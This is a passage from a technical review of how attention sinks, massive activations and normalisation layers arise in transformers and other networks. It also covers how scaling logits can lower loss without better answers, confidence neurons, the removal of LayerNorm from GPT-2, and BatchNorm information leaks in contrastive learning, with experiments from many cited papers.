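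Sinks are common, and more so in large models. Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads in Llama 3.1 that give the first token more than 80 per cent of their attention on average. It was 46 per cent in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73 per cent at 70 billion and 78 per cent at 405 billion. The first token is a convenient place for a sink because it is the only one that all the other tokens can attend to. Su and colleagues list similar sinks in other kinds of transformer, such as separator markers in older language models and plain background patches in image models.

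### Massive activations

Tokens that act as attention sinks usually also have a few extremely large activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a coordinate of a token's residual stream massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In Llama 2 7B, the largest magnitude is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. In Mixtral 8x7B, the largest reaches 7,100. For a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations at a given layer of Llama 2 7B are massive.

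The positions and values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. In Llama 2 7B they always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of only 141. Massive activations appear suddenly in the output of layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32, and then shrink.

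### From a massive activation to a fixed key

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trace how massive activations arise and attract attention in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and each early attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. These maps turn the vector of almost any first token towards the same direction. In each of the seven models tested, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

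An early feed-forward block then amplifies that direction. For an affected coordinate $k$, its output is approximately

$$\text{FFN}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is the direction and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number. Because of the square, a vector twice as well aligned with $s$ gives an output four times as large, while most tokens give almost nothing. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, which explains why they grow together and in fixed proportions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces massive activations to a single layer and links them to its normalisation and weights.

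The residual stream carries the large values forward until one or a few blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of the same size and opposite sign.

In between, normalisation turns the token into a near-constant. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 coordinates per token. If two of them are 2,557 and −1,507 and the others are around 0.2, the root mean square is about 46. Dividing by it gives about 55 and −32 for the two large coordinates and 0.004 for a typical other one. The information that distinguished this token from others has almost disappeared. Its key is therefore roughly

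$$k \approx 55\,r_1 - 32\,r_2$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are two fixed rows of the head's key matrix, so the key is nearly the same in every text. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other tokens, and the sink gets a high score whatever the text is about.

The order of events across layers mostly fits this chain. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compares the layer where activations jump in size with the layer where attention to the first token jumps. The activation jump comes two layers earlier in GPT-2 and one layer earlier in Pythia. In Llama, both jumps happen at the same layer, so timing alone cannot show which causes the other.

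Attention sinks can form other than through massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with other arrangements of normalisation, massive activations became far smaller but the sinks remained. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) finds that the variation in a model's hidden states shifts to different directions two or three layers before a sink appears. Editing this pattern after one layer changed the sinks in later layers, though some of those layers weakened the effect. How well the pattern predicted a sink varied between sets of prompts.

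### Why researchers call them implicit biases

A head's output for token $t$ has two parts, one from the sink $s$ and one from everything else:

$$y_t = a_{ts}\,v_s + \sum_{i \neq s} a_{ti}\,v_i$$

$a$ stands for attention weights and $v$ for value vectors. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens' contribution is nearly identical for every $t$ and very similar across texts. It therefore acts as a bias term, although the attention block has no bias parameter.

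"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" tests whether massive activations act as fixed biases by editing them in the layer where they first appear. Setting four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B made the perplexity infinite, whereas setting them to their average values left it at 5.47. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did not hurt performance. Small GPT-2 models trained with an explicit bias in the attention block never developed massive activations.

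In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the edits on a wide range of models. They found that the constancy was general, but that not all the models depended on it. The table gives some of the perplexities they measured on text from Wikipedia.

| Model | Unedited | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
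| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The effect of zeroing massive activations can vary as much within a model family as between families. Zeroing them raised the perplexity of Gemma 3 4B from 6.88 to 172 but barely affected the 12B version. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would fail. Models whose massive activations rise steeply, stay flat and then fall steeply across layers tended to degrade more, but Gemma 7B was an exception.

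Even a huge rise in perplexity after zeroing the constant shows only that the later layers of the trained model rely on it. Zeroing it gives those layers a kind of vector that did not occur in training. A model trained without the constant might have performed just as well, as the GPT-2 models with explicit biases did.

Implicit biases also occur outside attention. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, studied the average normalised vector that Phi-2's feed-forward blocks receive, excluding the first 16 tokens, which contain the attention sink. Most hidden units in these blocks are off most of the time. In the middle layers, the average vector keeps over 99.9 per cent of them off, and its effect is about 50 times stronger than that of their explicit bias parameters. Removing the residual stream's component along the average direction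 made strong firing about nine times as common, while removing an equally large component in a random direction had very little effect. The gates in Qwen2.5-1.5B have no bias parameters, so the average vector supplies the whole effect.

### No-op, bias or gate

Researchers disagree about why sinks form, but their explanations overlap. The most common one is that a sink lets a head act as a *no-op*, adding almost nothing to the residual stream. In the formula above, this happens when $a_{ts}$ is close to 1 and $v_s$ is close to zero. If $v_s$ is larger and $a_{ts}$ hardly varies, the sink adds a constant and acts as a bias. If $a_{ts}$ depends on the input, it acts as a gate, controlling how much information from the other tokens gets through. A model with thousands of heads could contain all three.

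Sun, Canziani and colleagues favour the explanation that attention sinks act as gates. Their retrained models lost almost all their sinks when each head had an explicit gate that responded to the current token's vector, but kept the sinks when the gate was a fixed number.

### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Attention averages information across tokens, and repeated averaging makes their vectors more alike. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit this mixing. They prove an upper limit on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's final vector. The limit is a sum over all paths between the two tokens through the layers, and each path contributes the product of its attention weights. In the earlier example, the sink made every ordinary weight about 31 times smaller, so a path with two steps between different tokens would contribute about 950 times less.

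To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the model. The change spread much further when they had removed the opening marker, and the sink with it. But removing the marker can damage a model in other ways, and some of the extra spread in Gemma may come from that damage. In small models that they trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

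The account also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. The Llama 3.1 figures fit the first prediction. For the second, Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. They found almost no sinks at 128 tokens and many at longer lengths.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues got a different result with models of 7 billion parameters. Raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens barely changed the share of heads with a sink, from 42 to 46 per cent. The share fell to 13 per cent when they counted the loss only at positions beyond the first 1,024 tokens, and to 1.2 per cent when they counted it only beyond the first 2,048. If the main purpose of sinks were to limit mixing in long texts, training on long-range predictions alone should have kept them. They conclude that sinks mostly help heads to ignore distant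 tokens when nearby ones are enough. The two sets of experiments differ greatly in scale, and nobody has yet reconciled them.

### Sinks as rescaling devices

Qiu, Huang and colleagues propose that attention sinks and very large coordinates in the residual stream both serve to shrink the other values during normalisation, which is done by softmax in attention and by RMSNorm in the residual stream. Besides massive activations, they study coordinates that are large for nearly every token, which they call *residual sinks*.

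The learned scales of RMSNorm support this reading. For coordinates that tend to be very large, the scale can be as small as 0.006, compared with an average of about 1. A very large coordinate raises the root mean square, so the division shrinks all the other coordinates. The small scale then almost removes the large coordinate itself. For example, a value of 55 after the division would leave the layer as 0.33.

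Training also suffered when Qiu, Huang and colleagues capped the size of activations in models with 2 billion parameters. A cap of 100 made training diverge, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970. By contrast, Sun, Canziani and colleagues reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 by normalising each block's output, and perplexity improved slightly. The results probably differ because a cap removes a way to rescale without replacing it, while an extra normalisation layer provides another.

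### Gradients that pile up at the first token

None of this explains why these activations become so large. Blocks read normalised vectors, so once two coordinates dominate a vector, making them ten times larger hardly changes what the next block receives. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) look for the explanation in the backward pass, which carries gradients from the loss back through the network during training.

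Attention weights carry gradients backward as well as values forward. If $g_t$ is the gradient at a head's output for token $t$, the gradient for the sink's value vector is

$$\nabla_{v_s} C = \sum_{t \geq s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give the sink a weight of 0.97. Any part their gradients share adds up to 970 times its size, while parts that vary independently mostly cancel and add up to about 31 times their typical size. The sink can therefore receive a very large gradient even though its value vector is close to zero.

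Chen and colleagues found this build-up in every model they examined. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B and their own smaller models, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. They measured the gradients in the public models after training, so these may not match the gradients that shaped those models.

A large activation reduces this gradient on its way to earlier layers. For an RMSNorm layer with input $x$ and output $y$, Chen and colleagues prove that

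$$\|\nabla_x C\| \leq \frac{\max_i |\gamma_i|}{\text{rms}(x)}\,\|\nabla_y C\|$$

where $\gamma$ is the learned scale and rms is the root mean square. With the value of 46 from the Llama example, the layer passes back at most a 46th of the gradient when the largest scale is 1.

If massive activations are a response to this pressure, relieving it by other means should make them smaller. Chen and colleagues therefore trained models in which each value vector becomes

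$$\hat{v} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + \kappa}\, v$$

for a positive number $\kappa$. This mainly shrinks short value vectors, such as those of sinks, along with the gradients that pass through them. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the typical excess at the first token fell from 40 times to 5.6 times. Massive activations shrank substantially and the sinks remained.

This change also affects the forward pass, so a control experiment kept the original values and altered only the gradients. Massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and many sinks survived. Of the evidence on why massive activations form, this control comes closest to isolating a cause, because its network computes exactly what a standard network with the same weights would.

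The theory explains what a large activation does once it exists, but not why training produces one, since gradient descent lowers the loss and does not directly favour smaller gradients. Perhaps large steps are unstable where gradients are large, so training settles only where something damps the gradients, as it settles at flat solutions in the linear networks of the previous section. Chen and colleagues do not show this. Their experiments cover only dense models similar to Llama and do not rule out that the data, the optimiser or numerical precision also contributes.

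Output gates may relieve the same pressure. Kim, Shin and Park (2026) point out in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* that a gate after the attention step scales both the output in the forward pass and the gradients in the backward pass. A gate value of 0.1 reduces each to a tenth.

### How massive activations grow during training

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) is the most detailed study of how massive activations grow during training. It uses public checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, along with experiments on small models trained for the study.

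Which coordinates become massive depends on the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in seed ended with entirely different top three coordinates: 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the last. In the standard run, the eventual top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the sink token's squared length then rose from 55 per cent at step 16,000 to 99 per cent at the end.

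These coordinates can substitute for one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of the top three lowered the attention on the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08. A restoration test on a single coordinate would therefore miss most of the effect.

The damping of gradients also depends on the whole group of large coordinates. McClendon and colleagues removed these coordinates one at a time and measured the gradient at the sink token. The gradient was inversely proportional to the token's root mean square whichever coordinate they removed, as Chen and colleagues' theory predicts. Removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5 per cent.

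Weight decay limits the growth. When McClendon and colleagues continued a run from near its peak, typical activations kept growing without weight decay but shrank with it, even at a constant learning rate. Across runs with different decay strengths $\lambda$, the peak size of the massive activation scaled roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so four times as much decay roughly halves the peak.

A simple balance reproduces this. Let $w$ be the size of the weights that write the massive activation, and suppose the push from training weakens as $w$ grows:

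$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c}{w} - \lambda w$$

Growth stops when the two terms are equal, at $w = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$. McClendon and colleagues chose the form $c/w$ to match the observed peaks, so those peaks are not an independent test of it. But the equation also implies that $w$ grows as the square root of time while decay is negligible, which they also observed. The balance does not explain the later decline, when the activation shrinks although its weights keep growing.

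Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw the same effect of weight decay in a model with 7 billion parameters. Without weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the share of heads with a sink fell from 46 to 34 per cent. Larger activations evidently do not mean more sinks, which makes sense if normalisation removes the extra size.

The optimiser also affects which coordinates training keeps. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients that maintain the large coordinates are about a hundred times too weak to offset weight decay, but Adam's rescaling makes them strong enough because it amplifies small, persistent gradients. A prediction based on the raw gradients alone would therefore be wrong, as it could be for the router and expert in the previous section.

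McClendon and colleagues also deliberately disturbed the activations and let training continue. Training rebuilt a coordinate they had removed and shrank one they had enlarged. It responded in much the same way to any change that made the token's root mean square equally large, so the largest coordinate did not seem to have a special role. The study's main limitation is scale, because they ran these controls only on a model with 51 million parameters, whose large coordinates form a continuous range. In fully trained Pythia models, a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, and the result may not hold there. The study also did not establish why some of the early leaders survive and others collapse.

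The same structure thus appears across training runs, though on different coordinates, and edits to trained models show that it often affects the output. Neither finding explains why training produces it. A sink that silences idle heads, limits mixing and rescales other signals will show all three effects in the finished model, whichever of them led training to form it. To find out which did, researchers have to remove one benefit at a time and retrain, as Chen and colleagues did for the gradients.

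## How normalisation layers let networks lower the loss

Massive activations change the scale of a token's vector, which causes the next normalisation layer to rescale all the other coordinates. Training can similarly use the model's last normalisation layer to raise or lower its confidence in its predictions without changing which answer ranks first. This change in confidence alone can reduce the loss.

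### Scale as a control on confidence

Researchers call the scores that enter the final softmax *logits*. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the correct one leads by a margin $m$. The loss is then

$$C = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.127. Doubling both logits doubles the margin and cuts the loss to 0.018, although the ranking stays the same. If the model instead prefers the wrong answer by 2, so that the margin is −2, doubling the logits raises the loss from 2.127 to 4.018.

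Larger logits therefore lower the average loss only if the model is right often enough. At 90 per cent accuracy, doubling a typical margin of 2 raises the average loss from 0.327 to 0.418. At 99 per cent accuracy, it lowers the average loss from 0.147 to 0.058. If the model gets every training example right, as can easily happen when fine-tuning on a small dataset, larger logits always lower the loss, so there is no best scale.

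Training can also easily change the scale of the logits, because the learned scale of the last normalisation layer multiplies all of them, as does the overall size of the unembedding matrix. Changing this scale is an architectural shortcut if the designers wanted better answers and not just better-calibrated probabilities.

### Growth when nothing limits the scale

A final normalisation layer blocks one way of enlarging the logits. It gives the same output for a vector $h$ and for $2h$, so the loss can't fall just because $h$ gets longer. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, prove that without this layer

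$$h \cdot \nabla_h C \leq -(1 - p_y)\,m$$

whenever the correct answer leads by a margin $m > 0$, where $p_y$ is its probability. The right-hand side is negative, so each gradient step on $h$ lengthens it. In the two-answer example with a margin of 2, $p_y$ is 0.88 and the right-hand side is about −0.24. Making $h$ 1 per cent longer would lower the loss by about 0.0024.

Kanavalau and colleagues call this growth "logit chasing". They observed it in language models with 1 to 30 million parameters, trained on simple stories without weight decay. During training, they gradually replaced normalisation layers with fixed scaling. When they also replaced the last one, the logits grew rapidly. An extra loss term that penalised differences between the length of $h$ and a fixed target largely stopped this. With that term, models with no normalisation left had a validation loss only 0.8 to 1.8 per cent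 higher than standard models, excluding one outlier run.

The theorem concerns only the length of $h$. Even with a final normalisation layer, training can enlarge the logits through that layer's learned scale or through the unembedding matrix.

Parts of a network can grow without making it more confident. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) tracks language models of very different widths and finds that the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks keep growing late in training, while the size of the logits seems to level off. The paper attributes the growth to a symmetry in which normalisation removes the overall scale of the residual stream, so the loss does not constrain that scale. Softmax has a different symmetry, in which adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logits (2, 0) and (102, 100), for example, give the same probabilities. *Symmetry-Compatible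 Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) finds that the growth of logits in its pretraining runs was mainly in this shared constant. Large raw logits are therefore poor evidence that a model has become more confident, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

### Scaling in place of learning

Small arithmetic tasks provide the clearest evidence that scaling can delay the intended change. Networks trained on these tasks often show *grokking*, which means they fit all their training examples early but handle new ones only much later. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) studied grokking in small networks, for example by training them on 40 per cent of all sums modulo 113.

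Once the networks had fitted the training examples, their weight updates pointed mostly in the same direction as the existing weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and the weights reached 0.9, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Such updates scale up the logits without changing the predictions. In a network with three layers and no biases, scaling up all the weights by 10 per cent makes the logits 33 per cent larger.

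Once the margin reaches 17, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds $1 + e^{-17}$ to 1, so the correct answer's computed probability becomes exactly 1 and its gradient becomes zero. In these experiments, generalisation stopped when such rounding errors began, and it stopped later with 64-bit numbers.

Prieto and colleagues then removed the part of each gradient $g$ that lies along the weights $\theta$:

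$$g_\perp = g - \frac{\theta \cdot g}{\theta \cdot \theta}\,\theta$$

With this change, the networks generalised without a long delay and without weight decay. A one-layer transformer trained on subtraction reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 400 steps. Training could evidently have found the general rule much earlier, but scaling had been lowering the loss instead.

Their account also explains why weight decay usually leads to grokking, but slowly. Weight decay shrinks the weights, while scaling enlarges them. At first, scaling lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the decay penalty, so it continues. Later the two effects balance, and only other changes to the weights can lower the sum of the loss and the penalty.

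Networks with more than one hidden layer also failed to generalise in the same settings when trained with squared error, which does not reward unlimited growth because a logit that is too large overshoots its target. Scaling up the logits is therefore not the only obstacle. The arithmetic tasks are also small enough for a network to memorise completely, whereas a language model in pretraining is wrong about many tokens, which limits how much it can lower the loss by scaling. Fine-tuning on a few thousand refusals looks more like the arithmetic tasks, though nobody has shown the same effect there.

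More recently, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, corrected the rounding error itself. This sped up grokking with weight decay and prevented a collapse in accuracy without it. They also found that, after memorisation, a balance between weight decay and Adam's $\epsilon$ limits the growth of the logits. Adam adds this small constant to the size of the gradient before dividing by it, which stops very small gradients from producing full-sized steps. Weight decay and $\epsilon$, which developers often leave at their defaults, can therefore determine how far scaling goes.

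### Confidence neurons

In ordinary pretraining, a model is often wrong and sometimes needs to be less confident. Some models have neurons in the last feed-forward block that lower confidence through the final normalisation layer. Researchers call them *confidence neurons* or *entropy neurons*, where entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons work.

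Confidence neurons have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the differences between logits, because they write nearly all of their output into directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions in its 768-dimensional residual stream. Writing into them makes the residual vector longer, so the final normalisation layer divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink.

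For example, suppose the residual vector has length 10 and the neuron adds a vector of length 10 in an ignored direction, at right angles to the residual vector. The total length becomes 14.1, so after normalisation the logits shrink to 71 per cent of their previous size. A margin of 2 falls to 1.41. If the model was right, the loss rises from 0.127 to 0.218, and if it was wrong, the loss falls from 2.127 to 1.632. The neuron therefore lowers the average loss if the model is wrong on more than about 15 per cent of such tokens.

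To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average value and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the test with the scale of the final normalisation layer frozen, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, freezing the scale made no significant difference. For six confidence neurons, it removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it.

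They found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Normalisation accounted for about 80 per cent of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia and Gemma models. The cause is unclear. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may contribute, because a version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout had more strongly ignored directions than one trained without it.

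When a passage occurs twice, a model can copy the second occurrence from the first and becomes very confident. In GPT-2 Small, one confidence neuron becomes much more active during the second occurrence. Holding its activation at the earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 per cent on artificially repeated text and up to 20 per cent on natural repetitions, so the extra activity makes the model less confident. This slightly raises the loss on correct predictions but prevents very large losses on confident mistakes.

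Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change confidence without relying on normalisation. These neurons shift the logits towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in the training data. If a model ignored its input, predicting that frequency distribution would give it the lowest next-token prediction loss.

Neither kind of neuron is a shortcut in pretraining, where good calibration is part of the task. But both are already there when later training begins. If that training penalised confident errors, it could partly meet its objective by making these neurons more active. The model would then be less confident but still rank the same wrong answer first.

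### Removing LayerNorm from trained models

Despite these effects, a trained model may not need normalisation at inference. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average across tokens, which makes the layer a linear map.

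Replacing every LayerNorm layer at once broke the models, so Baroni and colleagues replaced one at a time and fine-tuned after each replacement, for 300 to 800 steps in total. An extra loss term encouraged the vectors of different tokens to have similar standard deviations. As a control, they fine-tuned the original models for just as long with LayerNorm in place. The table compares the models' average loss per token on web pages (OpenWebText) and on a more varied collection (the Pile), excluding Pile sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

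| Model | OpenWebText, with LayerNorm | OpenWebText, without | Filtered Pile, with LayerNorm | Filtered Pile, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The increase in loss is small, at most 0.07. For GPT-2 XL, it corresponds to about 2.5 per cent higher perplexity on OpenWebText. Longer fine-tuning did not eliminate the increase.

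The confidence neurons stopped working, as expected from the mechanism. After LayerNorm was removed from GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons still stood out, but fixing them at their averages no longer affected the loss. Their effect had also weakened in the control model, so fine-tuning alone explains part of the change. The model without LayerNorm became overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. The paper lists the first gap as 0.0019, which does not fit the reported confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of these neurons is not the only cause of the overconfidence.

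Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 XL also failed badly on a few unusual texts. Its average loss on the unfiltered Pile was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the medians were almost the same (1.09 and 1.01). A tiny share of samples with enormous losses produced the whole difference in the averages. This is expected when nothing limits the size of the logits, since the loss on a wrong answer grows in proportion to the margin.

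GPT-2 does not need to compute a new scale for each token to predict ordinary text, but it does seem to need some control over scale. Baroni and colleagues fixed the scale to an average and trained the model to stay near it, and Kanavalau and colleagues used a similar extra term when they removed the final normalisation layer. The removal was also fragile, and gradients exploded in some runs. Neither group tested a model as large as current ones. Replacements such as Dynamic Tanh and GatedNorm, covered in a later section, keep some nonlinear control.

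A common way to inspect a model is to estimate how much an attention head contributes to the logits while treating the normalisation scale as fixed. In the original GPT-2 Small, the typical error of this estimate was 49 per cent of the true effect, and in the version without LayerNorm it was zero. If fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour mainly through the normalisation scale, someone using this method to look for shortcuts could easily miss the change.

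### A weight penalty that does not simplify the function

Normalisation can also defeat a term that designers add to the loss on purpose. An $L_2$ penalty adds $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the loss, where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector, in the hope that smaller weights will produce a simpler function and less overfitting. But if a normalisation layer follows the weights, then for any positive number $\alpha$

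$$y(\alpha w) = y(w)$$

Suppose $\|w\|^2$ is 100 and $\lambda$ is 0.001, so the penalty is 0.1. Shrinking every weight to a tenth of its size cuts the penalty by 99 per cent, to 0.001, but does not make the network simpler, because its output stays the same for every input. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) pointed this out and showed that the penalty instead affects the effective learning rate by changing the scale of the weights.

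When the weights are $\alpha$ times as long, their gradient is only $1/\alpha$ times as large. The step relative to the length of the weights then changes by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$, which gives an effective learning rate of

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}$$

Halving the weights makes their direction change four times as fast with SGD and twice as fast with Adam, where the effective learning rate is $\eta/\|w\|$.

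Without a penalty, noise in the gradients makes the weights longer and longer, and learning slows towards a halt. With one, the two effects eventually balance. If $c$ measures the strength of the noise, then for plain stochastic gradient descent the balance is

$$2\eta\lambda\|w\|^2 = \frac{c\,\eta^2}{\|w\|^2}$$

The left side is the shrinkage per step and the right side is the growth. The length of the weights is therefore proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, and the effective learning rate is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. (The paper gives $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, but its formulas and experiments fit $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$.) Doubling the penalty and halving the learning rate should then make little difference.

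In experiments on CIFAR-10 images with a small BatchNorm network, test error was indeed roughly constant along such combinations. Another experiment reset the weights to length 1 after every step, so the penalty could not act by shrinking them. The strength of the penalty then hardly mattered, except at very high values. This is good evidence that most of the penalty's usual benefit in that network came from raising the effective learning rate.

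The result also limits what weight decay can do about other shortcuts. Truong and Truong's theory of how decay slowly replaces a shortcut assumes that the intended solution has smaller weights. In a layer whose scale has no effect on the output, either solution can have weights of any size, so comparing their sizes doesn't show which one decay will favour. Decay can still matter where scale does affect the output, as with the learned scale of the last normalisation layer, if developers apply decay to it.

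Van Laarhoven's proposed remedy was to hold the length of the weights constant, but developers largely kept weight decay and came to use it to control step size. *Adaptive L2 Regularization in Person Re-Identification* (2020) summarises two of the follow-up studies. Hoffer and colleagues found that weight decay on the layers before BatchNorm keeps the length of the weights within a small range, which makes the step size steadier and easier to control through the learning rate. Loshchilov and a colleague showed that an $L_2$ penalty and weight decay are not equivalent under Adam, because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient. They recommended shrinking the weights in a separate step, as the now common optimiser AdamW does.

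### Information that leaked through BatchNorm

BatchNorm caused a different problem in contrastive learning, a way to train image networks without labels. The network receives two random crops of the same image and must match them. One crop gives a query $q$ and the other a matching key $k_+$, which the network must pick out from many keys of other images. The loss is

$$C = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_+/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\tau)}$$

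where $\tau$ is a constant that sets the scale of the scores. Designers do not care about the matching task itself. They hope that the network will learn to recognise what the images show.

He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, found that their network could match a query to its key without recognising anything in the picture. They split each batch of 256 images across eight processors, and BatchNorm computed its mean and standard deviation separately on each one. A query and its matching key went through the same processor in the same group of images, so those statistics affected both in similar ways. The wrong keys came from earlier batches, where the statistics were different. The network could therefore find the right key by comparing the effects of these statistics.

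The training curves fit this explanation. Accuracy on the matching task quickly rose above 99.9 per cent, while accuracy at classifying images from the learned features soon began to fall. He and colleagues fixed the problem by shuffling the images among the processors before computing the keys and restoring their order afterwards, so that each query and its key passed through BatchNorm in different groups. They kept the architecture and the loss the same, so the comparison isolates the leak well. A variant that took its matching keys from earlier batches never had the problem.

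This case is partly a data shortcut and partly an architectural one, because the useful cue was the make-up of the batch, which the network could access only through BatchNorm. The right test is to regroup the images into different batches, since restoring an old BatchNorm scale would leave the leak in place.

Leaks of this kind also occur with labelled data. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) describes an image classifier trained on batches that always contained two images from each of 16 classes. The classifier did well on new images grouped the same way and badly on random groups. The paper also reports a more realistic case, an object detector whose second stage classifies many regions of one picture together. When BatchNorm used statistics from those regions at test time, the detector scored 41.5 on a standard measure of accuracy. With fixed statistics from the training data, which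 carry no information about the other regions, it scored 30.7. Shuffling the regions among processors during training raised the score with fixed statistics to 41.7.

Later methods prevented this leak. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) computes the BatchNorm statistics across all processors, so that the right key and the wrong ones share them. Other methods use running averages instead of batch statistics for one of the two crops, or replace BatchNorm with LayerNorm. LayerNorm computes its statistics within a single example, so it cannot carry information from one example to another. Transformers that use LayerNorm or RMSNorm avoid the leak for the same reason, but their final layer still allows training to lower the loss through scale.

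## Experiments that add, remove or freeze a component and retrain

Kaiming He and colleagues confirmed the BatchNorm leak by removing it and retraining. Other researchers have studied attention sinks, gates and normalisation layers in the same way, by adding, removing or freezing one component and retraining the network to see which solution it reaches.

### Why retraining is a strong test

Edits to a finished model, such as setting its massive activations to zero, show what the model relies on, which may differ from what it needed during training. Retraining lets the other parts adapt to a change from the start. If a network retrained without a component performs as well as before, that component was only one way of meeting the objective. If a pattern such as a sink no longer forms once the network has an explicit component for the same job, the pattern probably formed to do that job.

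A fair comparison needs the same data, about the same number of parameters, and several random seeds, because two runs of the same design give slightly different results. It also needs a learning rate that suits each design, since a component can change how training proceeds as well as what the network can compute. Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and 48 layers, with and without gates on the attention output. At a learning rate of 0.004, the perplexities were 7.29 with gates and 7.42 without. At 0.008 they were 7.33 and 9.20. Testing only the higher rate would have made the benefit of the gates look far larger.

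### An explicit bias in place of massive activations

The first experiment of this kind on massive activations dates from 2024. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head one extra key $k'$ and one extra value $v'$, which are learned parameters and belong to no token:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^T\;\;k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^T\end{bmatrix}$$

A head can put its spare attention on $k'$, which adds a multiple of the fixed vector $v'$ to the head's output. Sink tokens with massive activations seemed to have the same effect in Llama 2 7B.

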